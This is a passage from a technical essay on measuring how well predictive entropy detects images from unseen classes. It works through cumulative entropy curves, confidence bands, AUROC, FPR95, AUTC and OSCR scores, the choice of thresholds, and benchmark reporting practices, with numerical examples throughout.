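where V is the variance of the logits when one draws classes with the tempered probabilities. As T approaches zero the prediction puts everything on the top class (if there is a single top class), and as T grows it approaches the uniform distribution. For (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is 0.464 at T = 0.5, 1.228 at T = 1 and 1.524 at T = 2.

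Raising the temperature T increases the entropies for both the held-out and the known classes, without the network learning anything about unseen classes. This is another reason to plot the known classes too.

Changing T can change how images rank by entropy, even though T is the same for all of them. With two classes the ranking stays the same, because the entropy depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by T keeps the gaps in order. With three or more classes, each image has several gaps, and T changes their relative weight. At low temperatures only the classes with logits closest to the top one matter, while at high temperatures more distant classes count too. For example, the prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) has an entropy of 0.693 at every temperature. A prediction that is (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) at T = 1 has a higher entropy than this at T = 1 but a lower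 one at T = 0.5, and the two entropies are equal at about T = 0.60.

Changing the softmax temperature T can change which of two images has the higher predictive entropy. This doesn't require a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never outputs. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) uses a four-class example, with probabilities of (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) for one image and (0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06) for another, to show that rankings by maximum probability change with T. The entropy ranking changes too. The first image has the higher entropy at T = 1 (1.33 versus 1.25) but the lower entropy at T = 0.3 (0.79 versus 0.97).

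Temperature can also change whether the two scores agree. In an example from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), the logits are (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. Their maximum probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the order flips. The first input has the higher entropy at both temperatures, so the two scores disagree about which input is more uncertain at T = 1 and agree at T = 3. The paper's claim that such flips are vanishingly rare seems too strong, since a flip only requires the two maximum probabilities to cross somewhere between the old temperature and the new one, but how often this happens will depend on the network.

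Results for ensembles should also state whether tempering was applied before or after averaging the members' predictions, because the order changes the entropy. For example, if T = 0.5 and two members predict (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), tempering each member before averaging gives an entropy of 0.57, while averaging first gives 0.43.

### Networks with a Dirichlet output

The evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues outputs an evidence number for each class. Adding one to each number gives the parameters α_k of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability vectors. The network's class probabilities are the mean of this distribution, α_k/S, where S is the sum of the parameters, and the predictive entropy is the entropy of these probabilities. Sensoy and colleagues also have a more direct measure of uncertainty, K/S, where K is the number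 of classes, but they used entropy to compare fairly with other methods.

Taking the Dirichlet mean discards S, much as the softmax discards the level of the logits. Malinin and Gales show that if α_k is the exponential of logit k, the Dirichlet mean is exactly the softmax output. With five classes, parameters of 1 each (no evidence) and parameters of 100 each (a lot of evidence, evenly balanced) both give the maximum entropy of 1.609, but K/S is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

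The decomposition carries over, with an average over the Dirichlet distribution in place of the average over members. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) derives the mutual information in closed form, and the average entropy that it subtracts is

Σ (α_k/S) [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function. For whole-number parameters the bracket is just 1/(α_k + 1) + … + 1/S. With parameters of 1 each, this is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 1.283, leaving a mutual information of 0.326. With parameters of 100 each, the mutual information is about 0.004. The drop is in the right direction, but 0.326 is a small share of 1.609 for a network that has no evidence whatever. Wimmer and colleagues object to mutual information on this ground, arguing that complete ignorance should get the highest possible epistemic uncertainty.

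A method with easy formulas can still be poor at detection. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) report a benchmark in *probly* in which evidential networks trained on ImageNet were among the worst methods at detecting images from other datasets.

### The bias from few members

An ensemble of five networks is usually meant to approximate the average prediction of all the networks that the same training could have produced. On average, its entropy underestimates the entropy of that larger average. The effect is largest when each member assigns all its probability to a single class, because the averaged prediction is then the share of votes for each class. The table gives the expected entropy for two such cases, in which the votes across all possible networks split evenly between two classes or among five.

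| Members | Two classes, long-run entropy 0.693 | Five classes, long-run entropy 1.609 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.555 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 1.119 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 1.375 |
| 100 | 0.688 | 1.589 |

For votes of this kind, *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) approximates the shortfall as (m − 1)/(2N), where m is the number of possible outcomes and N is the number of samples. For two classes and ten members, this gives 0.05, close to the 0.053 in the table. The approximation is less accurate for very small ensembles.

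Real members are rarely certain, so the bias is smaller. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) analyses mutual information by expanding the entropy around the mean prediction. The same expansion gives a shortfall of about 1/(2M) times the sum, over classes, of the variance of the members' probabilities divided by their mean. The shortfall is zero when the members agree on an image, so the bias mainly affects images on which they disagree. In a successful test, these are the images of held-out classes, so a small ensemble tends to understate the gap between the two groups.

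All of the shortfall is in the mutual information, because the average member entropy is unbiased. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) gives an exact decomposition. If we divide a large ensemble into equal smaller ones, its mutual information is the average mutual information within the small ensembles plus the disagreement between them. An estimate from only one small ensemble misses that disagreement. Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 networks into such groups and found that the disagreement between groups on house numbers shrank as the groups grew.

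Comparisons between methods should use similar numbers of predictions where possible. On CIFAR-10, Louizos and Welling compared an ensemble of five networks with methods that averaged 100 samples, so part of any difference in entropy may come from the different numbers of predictions. This is a bias only if the question is about ensembles in general, because for someone who will deploy those five networks, the computed entropy is exact.

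## Drawing and reading the cumulative curves

For a group of n test images, the empirical CDF is

F(t) = (number of images with entropy at most t) / n.

The cumulative curve for a group of n images starts at height 0 and runs left to right along the entropy axis, stepping up by 1/n at each image's entropy. If three images share a value, the curve steps up by 3/n there. It reaches 1 at the highest entropy in the group, which is at most ln K. With 5,000 images, each one raises the curve by only 0.0002, so the curve looks smooth in print.

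### Reading one curve

The height of the curve at a low entropy is the share of confident predictions. With five known classes, a top probability of 0.99 means an entropy of about 0.06, so the height there is roughly the share of images with a top probability of at least 0.99.

Reading the curve in the other direction, from height to entropy, gives quantiles. A horizontal line at height 0.5 meets the curve at the median entropy. If the curve jumps past 0.5, the median is the entropy at which it jumps. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, define every quantile this way, as the smallest value at which the curve reaches the required height.

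A steep stretch means that many images have similar entropies, and a flat stretch means that no image has an entropy in that range. Many published curves seem to jump at zero. A softmax output never has exactly zero entropy, but if the top logit is 20 above each of the other four, the entropy is less than a millionth, and such images form a vertical line at the left edge of the plot. For held-out classes, the height of that line is the share of images on which the network is practically certain and wrong.

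A lower curve means more uncertainty, so for unseen classes Louizos and Welling prefer curves near the bottom right of the plot.

Their first curves came from networks trained on MNIST digits and tested on notMNIST letters. The entropy axis ran from 0 to 2.5, slightly beyond the maximum for ten classes. The network with weight decay had a median entropy of almost zero, so for about half of the letters it put nearly all its probability on a single digit. It misclassified only 0.6% of real digits. The curve for dropout sampling was in the middle, and the curve for the two researchers' own method was the lowest.

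### Histograms against curves

Louizos and Welling switched from histograms to cumulative curves because they thought the curves "more informative". A reasonable argument for the switch is that a cumulative curve has no bin width or similar setting to choose. *Visualizing distributions*, a textbook chapter, points out that histograms and smoothed density plots both depend heavily on such a setting and are therefore interpretations of the data. Bins that are too wide hide small features, and bins that are too narrow produce a spiky plot in which the main trend is hard to see.

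A histogram of entropies loses the most detail near zero. Suppose K = 5 and the histogram has ten equal bins. The first bin runs from 0 to 0.16, which covers top probabilities from 1 down to about 0.97. A network with an entropy of 0.001 on every image (a top probability of about 0.9999) gets the same histogram as one with an entropy of 0.15 on every image. Their cumulative curves would rise at different entropies, though the reader would have to look closely to see this on a plot of the full entropy range.

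*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) lists a tendency to over-smooth and trouble with bounded data among the weaknesses of density plots. Entropy is bounded at both ends, and the values for known images cluster near the lower bound, so a simple smoother places some of their density below zero, even though entropy can't be negative. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* corrects for this by reflecting that part of the density back across the boundary.

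Cumulative curves also make some things harder to see. A cluster of images appears as a steep stretch instead of a peak, and most people are worse at judging slopes than at spotting peaks. In the histograms of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the peak near zero for dropout on letters is obvious. As a curve, the same images would produce an early rise close to the vertical axis. Since F(t) counts everything to the left of t, a surplus of images near zero also lifts the curve for a long way to the right, and readers may mistake this for a difference at medium entropies. Small groups at the high end are almost invisible. If 1% of known images have very high entropy, the curve runs 0.01 below the top of the plot, about the thickness of a line.

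Both plots use the same list of numbers, so a researcher who publishes the entropies lets readers draw whichever they like.

### Two curves and the area between them

For known classes, the curve should instead rise early and run near the upper left corner, because most predictions should be confident. Kristiadi, Däubener and Fischer (2019), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks*, drew curves for both digits and letters and stated which shape is preferable for each. *Robust Partial-Label Learning by Leveraging Class Activation Values* (2025) still uses this plot, with dark lines for digits, light lines for letters, and entropies scaled to the range 0 to 1.

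The curve for known classes should approach the upper left corner only as closely as the network's accuracy justifies. A network that misclassifies 16% of the images from known classes should not predict all of them with certainty.

Here is a small example with K = 5 and five test images in each group.

- Known classes: 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 1.10
- Held-out classes: 0.15, 0.50, 0.90, 1.20, 1.40

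Each image raises its group's curve by 0.2. The known curve first rises at an entropy of 0.05, reaches 0.8 by 0.30, and stays flat until 1.10, where it reaches 1. The held-out curve first rises at 0.15 and climbs in widely spaced steps, reaching 1 only at 1.40. The median entropy is 0.20 for the known images and 0.90 for the held-out images. The known image at 1.10 and the held-out image at 0.15 would each fit better in the other group.

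The table follows both curves from left to right.

| Entropy range | Known curve | Held-out curve | Gap | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
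| 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1.10 to 1.20 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1.20 to 1.40 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1.40 to 1.61 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.48, which is the area between the curves. This area equals the difference between the mean entropy of the held-out images (0.83) and that of the known images (0.35).

The area between the two curves equals the difference between the groups' mean entropies. An image with entropy h raises its group's curve by 1/n from h to the right end of the axis at ln K, so it adds (ln K − h)/n to the area under that curve. Summed over all n images in the group, the area is ln K minus the group's mean entropy. In the example, the two areas are 1.259 and 0.779. Subtracting one from the other cancels ln K and leaves the difference between the means. If the curves cross, the rule still holds as long as the area is counted as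 negative wherever the held-out curve is higher.

The area is therefore easy to see and compute, but it depends on the scale of the entropies as well as on how well they separate the groups. Halving every entropy in the example would reduce the area to 0.24 but would not change the order of the images, so the AUROC would stay the same.

### Curves that cross

If one method's held-out curve is lower than another's at every entropy, that method makes fewer confident predictions, whatever entropy threshold defines "confident". Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. Budde and colleagues note that it also guarantees a mean entropy at least as high as the other method's.

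The reverse doesn't hold, because a higher mean is compatible with curves that cross. Take two methods with the following shares of held-out images.

| | Entropy at most 0.1 | Entropy at most 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10% | 60% |
| Method B | 20% | 40% |

Method A makes fewer very confident mistakes, but Method B gives more images a nearly uniform prediction. Flagging every image with entropy above 0.1 would miss 10% of the held-out images with Method A and 20% with Method B. At a threshold of 1.0, the misses would be 60% and 40%, so the curves must cross somewhere between the two thresholds. The plot alone isn't enough to choose a method, because the choice depends on the threshold and on how many known images each method would flag there.

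In an extreme case, two methods have the same mean entropy but clearly different curves. If one method gives every held-out image an entropy of 0.8, and another gives half of them 0 and half 1.6, both means are 0.8. The second method is practically certain about half of the held-out images, which for most purposes is much worse.

### The missing curve

The 2017 plots show only the unseen classes, which is a serious flaw. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had drawn histograms for both seen and unseen classes, so the change to cumulative curves removed the bins but also left out the seen classes. The 2018 repetition left them out too.

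A model that ignores its input and always predicts a uniform distribution over the K classes has entropy ln K on every image, so its curve stays at 0 until it jumps to 1 at the far right of the plot. By the stated criterion, no method could do better. If the plot also included the known classes, their curve would coincide with the curve for the held-out classes.

Real networks can come close to this. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) trained a Bayesian network on CIFAR-10 and drew entropy histograms for 5,000 of its test images and 5,000 SVHN house numbers. One setting controlled how close the weights stayed to their prior. At a low value, the network was confident on CIFAR-10, and its entropies on house numbers were widely spread. Raising the value raised the entropies of both groups, at first mostly for the house numbers. At a very high value,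 the weights hardly moved from the prior and both histograms became a narrow spike at high entropy, so a test on house numbers alone would rate this network as excellent.

Wu and Klabjan (2021) found a similar problem in *Logit-based Uncertainty Measure in Classification*, where they compared uncertainty measures on networks trained on MNIST. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the evidential network seemed best, with most of its uncertainty values above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tried USPS, a set of lower-resolution handwritten digits, enlarged to fit the network. The evidential network also gave high uncertainty to many of these images, which are blurry but belong to known classes. Wu and Klabjan call the network over-conservative and think a blurry digit should get an intermediate value. That view is a matter of judgement, and they were promoting a rival method,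 but the FashionMNIST curve could not have shown how the network treats blurry digits.

Louizos and Welling reported error rates for the known classes alongside their 2017 plots. Those error rates rule out a model that always predicts a uniform distribution, because it would be no more accurate than random guessing.

The reply only partly works, because accuracy doesn't depend on how far ahead the top class is. Suppose the earlier network, which was right 84% of the time but equally unsure of every image, instead gave 0.24 to its top class and 0.19 to each of the others. Its entropy would be 1.605 on every image, against a maximum of 1.609. Its curve for the held-out classes would be almost ideal and its error rate respectable, but its entropies would be useless for telling trucks from cats. A high softmax temperature has much the same effect.

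Kristiadi and colleagues report a milder case among real methods. They measured the average top probability on digits and letters for multiplicative normalizing flows and for another Bayesian network, whose weight matrices have Gaussian distributions with a simple covariance structure. The averages on the letters were nearly equal (0.504 and 0.507), so the letters alone don't separate the two methods. On the digits, where confidence is appropriate, the normalizing flows were more confident (0.959 against 0.938), and their AUROC was also higher (0.977 against 0.964).

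Accuracy can even mislead a reader of these curves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained several versions of AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The version with dropout sampling was underconfident even on CIFAR-10 images, which they suggest may explain its high entropy on unseen data. Its test accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary single network, which was overconfident. Dropout therefore looked better on both accuracy and the unseen-class curves, and a reader with only those results would have missed its underconfidence.

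A method with low confidence on the known classes can still be good at detection. In one experiment in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020), networks learned the clothing classes of FashionMNIST and then received MNIST digits as unseen images. A Bayesian network was underconfident on clothing but still detected the digits well, because its predictive entropies were even higher for them. The gap between the two curves therefore matters more than the position of either one, so judging detection requires plotting both.

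### How much chance can move a curve

A curve from 5,000 test images is an estimate of the curve that one would get from unlimited images of the same classes. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. Its three namesakes proved a version in 1956, and Pascal Massart refined it in 1990. In the form that Budde and colleagues give, the true curve stays within

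ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the empirical one at every point, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(2/δ) = 3.689. With n = 5,000, this gives ε = 0.019, so the experimenter can draw a band 0.019 above and 0.019 below the curve. With the 1,000 images of a single held-out class, ε = 0.043. With the five images of the worked example it is 0.61, and the band fills most of the plot.

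The guarantee covers the whole curve at once, so it still holds if a reader picks the most interesting point after seeing the plot. This makes the band wider than an interval for one entropy value chosen in advance. For 5,000 images, the usual 95% interval is ±0.014 at a height of 0.5 and ±0.006 at a height of 0.05. Someone interested in a single number, such as the share of held-out images with entropy below 0.06, should choose the cutoff before seeing the plot and use the narrower interval.

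The band also gives a range for the median. With 5,000 images, the true median lies between the entropies at which the empirical curve reaches about 0.481 and 0.519. This range is narrow where the curve is steep but can be very wide where it is flat.

A plot with seven methods needs slightly wider bands, since each 95% band may fail separately. Dividing δ by seven widens them from 0.019 to 0.024 and restores 95% confidence for all seven together.

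The curves for known and held-out classes can differ by chance alone. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) quotes a bound on this difference for two independent samples of equal size n from the same continuous distribution. When n is at least 458, the probability that the largest vertical gap exceeds d is at most 2 exp(−nd²). For two groups of 5,000 images, a gap above about 0.027 would therefore occur less than 5% of the time if the entropies had the same distribution. Most published gaps between known and unseen classes are far larger.

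The bound assumes independent samples, so it doesn't suit a comparison of two methods on the same held-out images. A truck that looks like a car, for example, may get low entropy from both methods. For such comparisons, it is better to compare the two entropies image by image.

All these calculations treat the trained network as fixed and account only for the sampling of test images. Retraining the network from another random seed gives a different curve. This variation can be large, as in the earlier example with house numbers, and using more test images won't reduce it. A different class split can also move the curves. An experimenter making a claim about a training method should therefore train several networks and draw a curve for each, because a narrow band around one network's curve doesn't show how much the curves vary between networks.

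## Turning two curves into a detection score

Choosing an entropy threshold t gives a detector that flags every image whose entropy exceeds t. The detection rate is the share of held-out images it flags, 1 − F_out(t), where F_out is the held-out curve. The false-alarm rate is the share of known images it flags, 1 − F_in(t), where F_in is the known curve. On the plot, each rate is the vertical distance at t from its curve to the top edge.

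### The ROC curve and its area

Lowering t can only raise the two rates or leave them unchanged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every t. For the ten entropies of the earlier example, it is a staircase with these outer corners:

| Threshold t | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0 | 0 |
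| 1.10 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 0.30 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.10 | 3/5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

As t falls, the staircase goes up by 1/5 at each held-out entropy and right by 1/5 at each known one. The AUROC is the area under it. Each known image adds a strip of width 1/5, and the height of the strip is the share of held-out images with higher entropy than that image. With n known images of entropies h_i, and no ties, the area is therefore

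AUROC = (1/n) Σ [1 − F_out(h_i)].

In the example the heights are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.80. This average is also the share of all pairs (one known image and one held-out image) in which the held-out image has the higher entropy. The five held-out images have higher entropy than 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5 known images, which makes 20 of 25 pairs, or 0.80. Where a known and a held-out image tie, the ROC curve runs diagonally, and the triangle under the diagonal adds half a pair to the area. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives the AUROC as a sum of trapezoids under the curve.

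An AUROC below 50% means the unseen images tend to have lower entropy than the known ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, an ordinary network trained on 500 MNIST digits had an AUROC of 14.5% against Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. It was usually more certain about the Omniglot characters than about digits. A Bayesian network trained on 500 digits reached 99.1%.

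The vertical gap between the cumulative curves, F_in(t) − F_out(t), equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, the gap is largest at t = 0.30, where it is 0.6 because the detector flags 4/5 of the held-out images and 1/5 of the known ones. The largest gap in absolute value is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. When the two groups are the same size, the best accuracy a single threshold can reach in this example is (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%.

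### Scores that depend on the entropy scale

Suppose we replace every entropy H in the example with 1.609 − (1.609 − H)/10, which moves each one nine tenths of the way to the maximum. We could get these values by mixing each prediction with enough of the uniform distribution. The top class would stay the same, so the accuracy wouldn't change.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy, held-out | 0.83 | 1.53 |
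| Mean entropy, known | 0.35 | 1.48 |
| Lowest held-out entropy | 0.15 | 1.46 |
| Area between the curves | 0.48 | 0.048 |
| Largest vertical gap | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The detector is as good as before, because every old threshold has a new counterpart that flags exactly the same images. But the held-out curve now stays at zero until 1.46, which would make the detector look much better if we plotted that curve alone, and the area between the curves has shrunk to a tenth, which would make it look much worse.

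Some researchers do want a score that responds to the scale. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated nine detectors and showed that some with the same AUROC separated the two groups far more clearly than others. They prefer clear separation because it leaves a wider range of sensible thresholds. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For detector scores between 0 and 1, it is the average of the areas under two curves, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, each plotted against the threshold. A lower AUTC is better.

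For entropies divided by ln K, the AUTC turns out to be the area between the cumulative curves in another form. The area under the miss-rate curve is 1 minus the held-out mean, and the area under the false-alarm curve is the known mean, so

AUTC = ½ [1 − (mean held-out entropy − mean known entropy) / ln K].

The AUTC is 0.35 for the original example and 0.485 after the rescaling, close to the 0.5 of a random detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that transforming the scores changes the AUTC, and they leave open whether clearer separation makes detection more robust. Clearer separation might help if new images shift all entropies by a fixed amount. But stretching the scale also widens the range of sensible thresholds without moving any image across a threshold, so the AUTC is a doubtful basis for comparing methods whose scores have different scales.

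The two kinds of score can agree in practice. Kristiadi and colleagues compared six methods on digits and letters, and the difference in average top probability ranks them in the same order as AUROC, which ranges from 0.993 for their own method down to 0.848 for a Bayesian network trained by noisy K-FAC.

In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, the Bayesian method had the most convincing entropy histograms on two of three network designs, but the detection scores gave no clear ranking across designs. Part of the mismatch may arise because the paper drew its histograms from entropies but computed its detection scores from the maximum softmax probability.

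### Equal areas, different detectors

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Consider two methods:

- With Method A, half of the held-out images have higher entropy than every known image. The other half have the same distribution of entropies as the known images.
- With Method B, half of the known images have lower entropy than every held-out image. The other half have the same distribution of entropies as the held-out images.

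| | AUROC | Largest gap | Detection at 5% false alarms | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.75 | 0.5 | 52.5% | 90% |
| Method B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 10% | 47.5% |

Method A suits a user who can tolerate only a few false alarms, and Method B suits a user who needs to catch most out-of-distribution inputs. Neither the AUROC nor the largest gap between the curves shows this difference.

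The last column is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, usually called FPR95 or FPR@95 and often reported alongside the AUROC. It can look much worse than the AUROC for the same detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, predictive entropy separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 91.1%, but detecting 95% of the house numbers meant flagging 32.2% of the CIFAR-10 images.

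In the ten-image example, 95% detection requires finding all five held-out images. The threshold must be below 0.15, which gives a false-alarm rate of 60%. One held-out image determines this rate, whereas the AUROC uses all five.

### Which group is positive

FPR95 can mean two different quantities, depending on which class is positive. If OOD images are the positive class, it is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, as above. If known images are the positive class, it is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images. Both happen to be 60% in the example. If the lowest held-out entropy were 0.40 instead of 0.15, the first would drop to 20% and the second would stay at 60%. The AUROC is the same under either convention because it compares the same pairs of known and OOD images.

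*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, treats OOD images as positive and cites Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent. However, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the same paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, and the first version of OpenOOD, among works that treat known images as positive. Readers should therefore check how two papers define FPR95 before comparing their values.

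Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, treat known images as positive. They collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, and compared them with an older set of unseen images, IN1k-OOD. With the best of 21 detectors chosen separately for each set and score, the AUROCs were nearly equal (84.2% and 83.3%), but the detector accepted 65.0% of the new images and 48.2% of the older ones. These figures mix several ROC curves, but with one fixed detector the acceptance rates still differed by 12 points. Chance doesn't explain this difference, because the standard error of an acceptance rate is at most 1/(2√n), which is under 2 points for 655 images.

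### Rare unseen classes

Holding out five of CIFAR-10's ten classes gives a test set with equal numbers of images from known and unseen classes, a balance few applications have. On this test set, a detector that flags 80% of the images from unseen classes and 20% of those from known classes is right in 80% of its alarms. If only 1% of incoming images belong to unseen classes, the same detector flags 80 of the 100 unseen-class images in every 10,000, along with 1,980 of the 9,900 known-class images, so only about 4% of its 2,060 alarms are right.

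If a share π of the images is unseen, D is the detection rate and A the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

precision = πD / [πD + (1 − π)A].

For half the alarms to be right at π = 1% and D = 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. So when unseen classes are rare, the far left of the ROC curve matters most, and we can learn little about that region from the false-alarm rate at 95% detection.

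Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, reject the AUROC because it ignores how rare the unseen images are. They consider it too optimistic when known images greatly outnumber unseen ones. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detection in graph data, gives the same warning. The AUROC still accurately describes a pair with one image from each group in such cases, but it should not be read as the reliability of an alarm.

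Ahmed and Courville use average precision instead. With all test images ranked from highest to lowest entropy, this is the mean of the precisions computed down to each held-out image. Recall, the other quantity in their formula, is the detection rate. In the example the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8, so the average precision is 0.835. If each known image occurred ten times, the average precision would drop to 0.53, while the AUROC would stay at 0.80.

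Average precision therefore depends on the share of test images that come from held-out classes, which may be unrelated to the share of images from unseen classes in deployment. A random detector scores about 0.5 on a large test set with five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes held out, but only about 0.1 with one class held out. Results from splits of different sizes aren't comparable without the random detector's score for each split. A researcher who knows the likely share in deployment can get a more relevant score by using it in the formula for precision.

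### Counting correct labels as well

All the scores so far count an accepted known image as a success, even if the classifier mislabels it. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which also takes the labels into account. It plots the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unseen images that it accepts, so known images are the positive class. The usual version applies a threshold to softmax probabilities, but entropy works the same way.

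At the right end, where the system accepts every input, the curve's height equals the closed-set accuracy. The area under the curve can't exceed that accuracy, however good the detection is.

Suppose the network mislabels one of the five known images in the example. The area under the OSCR curve is 0.72 if that image is the one with entropy 1.10, but only 0.60 if it is the one with entropy 0.05, because a confident mistake is accepted at almost every threshold. The AUROC is 0.80 in both cases. The AUROC and the accuracy are still worth reporting separately, because the OSCR area alone doesn't show whether a method gained from better labels or better detection. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) adds that the OSCR measure may be biased when the known classes have different numbers of test images.

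### Choosing the threshold

The threshold of 0.30 in the example is an oracle threshold because it was chosen using the held-out entropies. Someone deploying a classifier has only validation images of the known classes.

To allow 5% false alarms, a user can sort the entropies of these validation images and put the threshold at the 95th percentile. Training images would make the threshold too low, because the network's predictions tend to have lower entropy on images it was trained on. With 1,000 validation images, the true false-alarm rate may differ from 5% by about 1.4 percentage points. This procedure controls only the false-alarm rate. The held-out curve gives the detection rate at that threshold, and that rate will differ from one unseen class to another.

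Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how much this matters by testing ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10. This detector uses the maximum softmax probability after temperature scaling and a small change to the image.

| Threshold for ODIN | CIFAR-10 images flagged | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, with equal error rates on house numbers | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images | 5.0% | 50.9% |
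| Equal error rates on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 17.0% |

Part of the jump from 18.5% to 50.9% is due to the lower false-alarm rate, since all three rows lie on the same ROC curve. Choosing a favorable threshold for each unseen dataset, as the oracle does, makes the method look better than it is. Setting the threshold on CIFAR-100 came close to the oracle for house numbers, but the same threshold was far too strict for TinyImageNet, where the oracle's false-alarm rate was only 4.7%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend a single threshold for all unseen datasets, set either on known images or on a separate set of OOD images not used in the final test.

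The two versions of FPR95 also differ in whether a user can set the threshold in advance. A user needs only known images to set a threshold that accepts 95% of them, but needs OOD scores to set one that detects 95% of OOD images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, sets its threshold to detect 95% of anomalies. It also found that on harder anomalies, AUROC and the false-alarm rate at that threshold could rank detectors differently.

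### What current benchmarks report

The main tables of OpenOOD v1.5 give the AUROC and closed-set accuracy from three training runs, except on the full ImageNet. An online table gives average precision (as the area under the precision–recall curve) and FPR95. The AUROC is an average over several datasets, grouped into near-OOD sets, which resemble the known images, and far-OOD sets, which don't. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the maximum softmax probability as its score had an AUROC of 88.0% on the near sets and 90.7% on the far ones.

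Zhang and colleagues choose settings on validation images that are separate from the test images. For CIFAR-10, the OOD validation images come from 20 TinyImageNet classes that don't occur in the test set.

Papers from 2026 mostly follow this pattern, with small differences that affect comparisons. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) reports only accuracy and AUROC. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROC and FPR95. *AOE* (2026) uses the OpenOOD protocol and reports all three, but it treats known images as positive, so its FPR95 differs from the one OpenOOD v1.5 defines.

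Open-set researchers more often use the OSCR curve. *GHOST* (2025) makes it the primary measure, but cautions that the area under it has many of the AUROC's problems, since no system operates at all thresholds at once. *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports both the area and the curve's height where the system accepts 5% of images from unseen classes. That height corresponds to a single threshold, but finding the threshold requires images from those classes.

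## How the choice of held-out classes changes the result

Holding out different classes from the same dataset can give very different detection scores. Ahmed and Courville measured this variation as part of an argument about which unseen images a test should use.

They object to taking the unseen images from a second dataset, because a detector can then succeed by responding to the camera or the image compression. To show how easy such a test can be, they fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, and flagged images with improbable pixels. Although this model contains no information about objects, its average precision was 99.0% against resized TinyImageNet images and 99.8% against resized LSUN scenes, but only 58.1% against cropped LSUN scenes. When the unseen images came from a held-out CIFAR-10 class, it averaged 11.2%, compared with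 10% for random scores.

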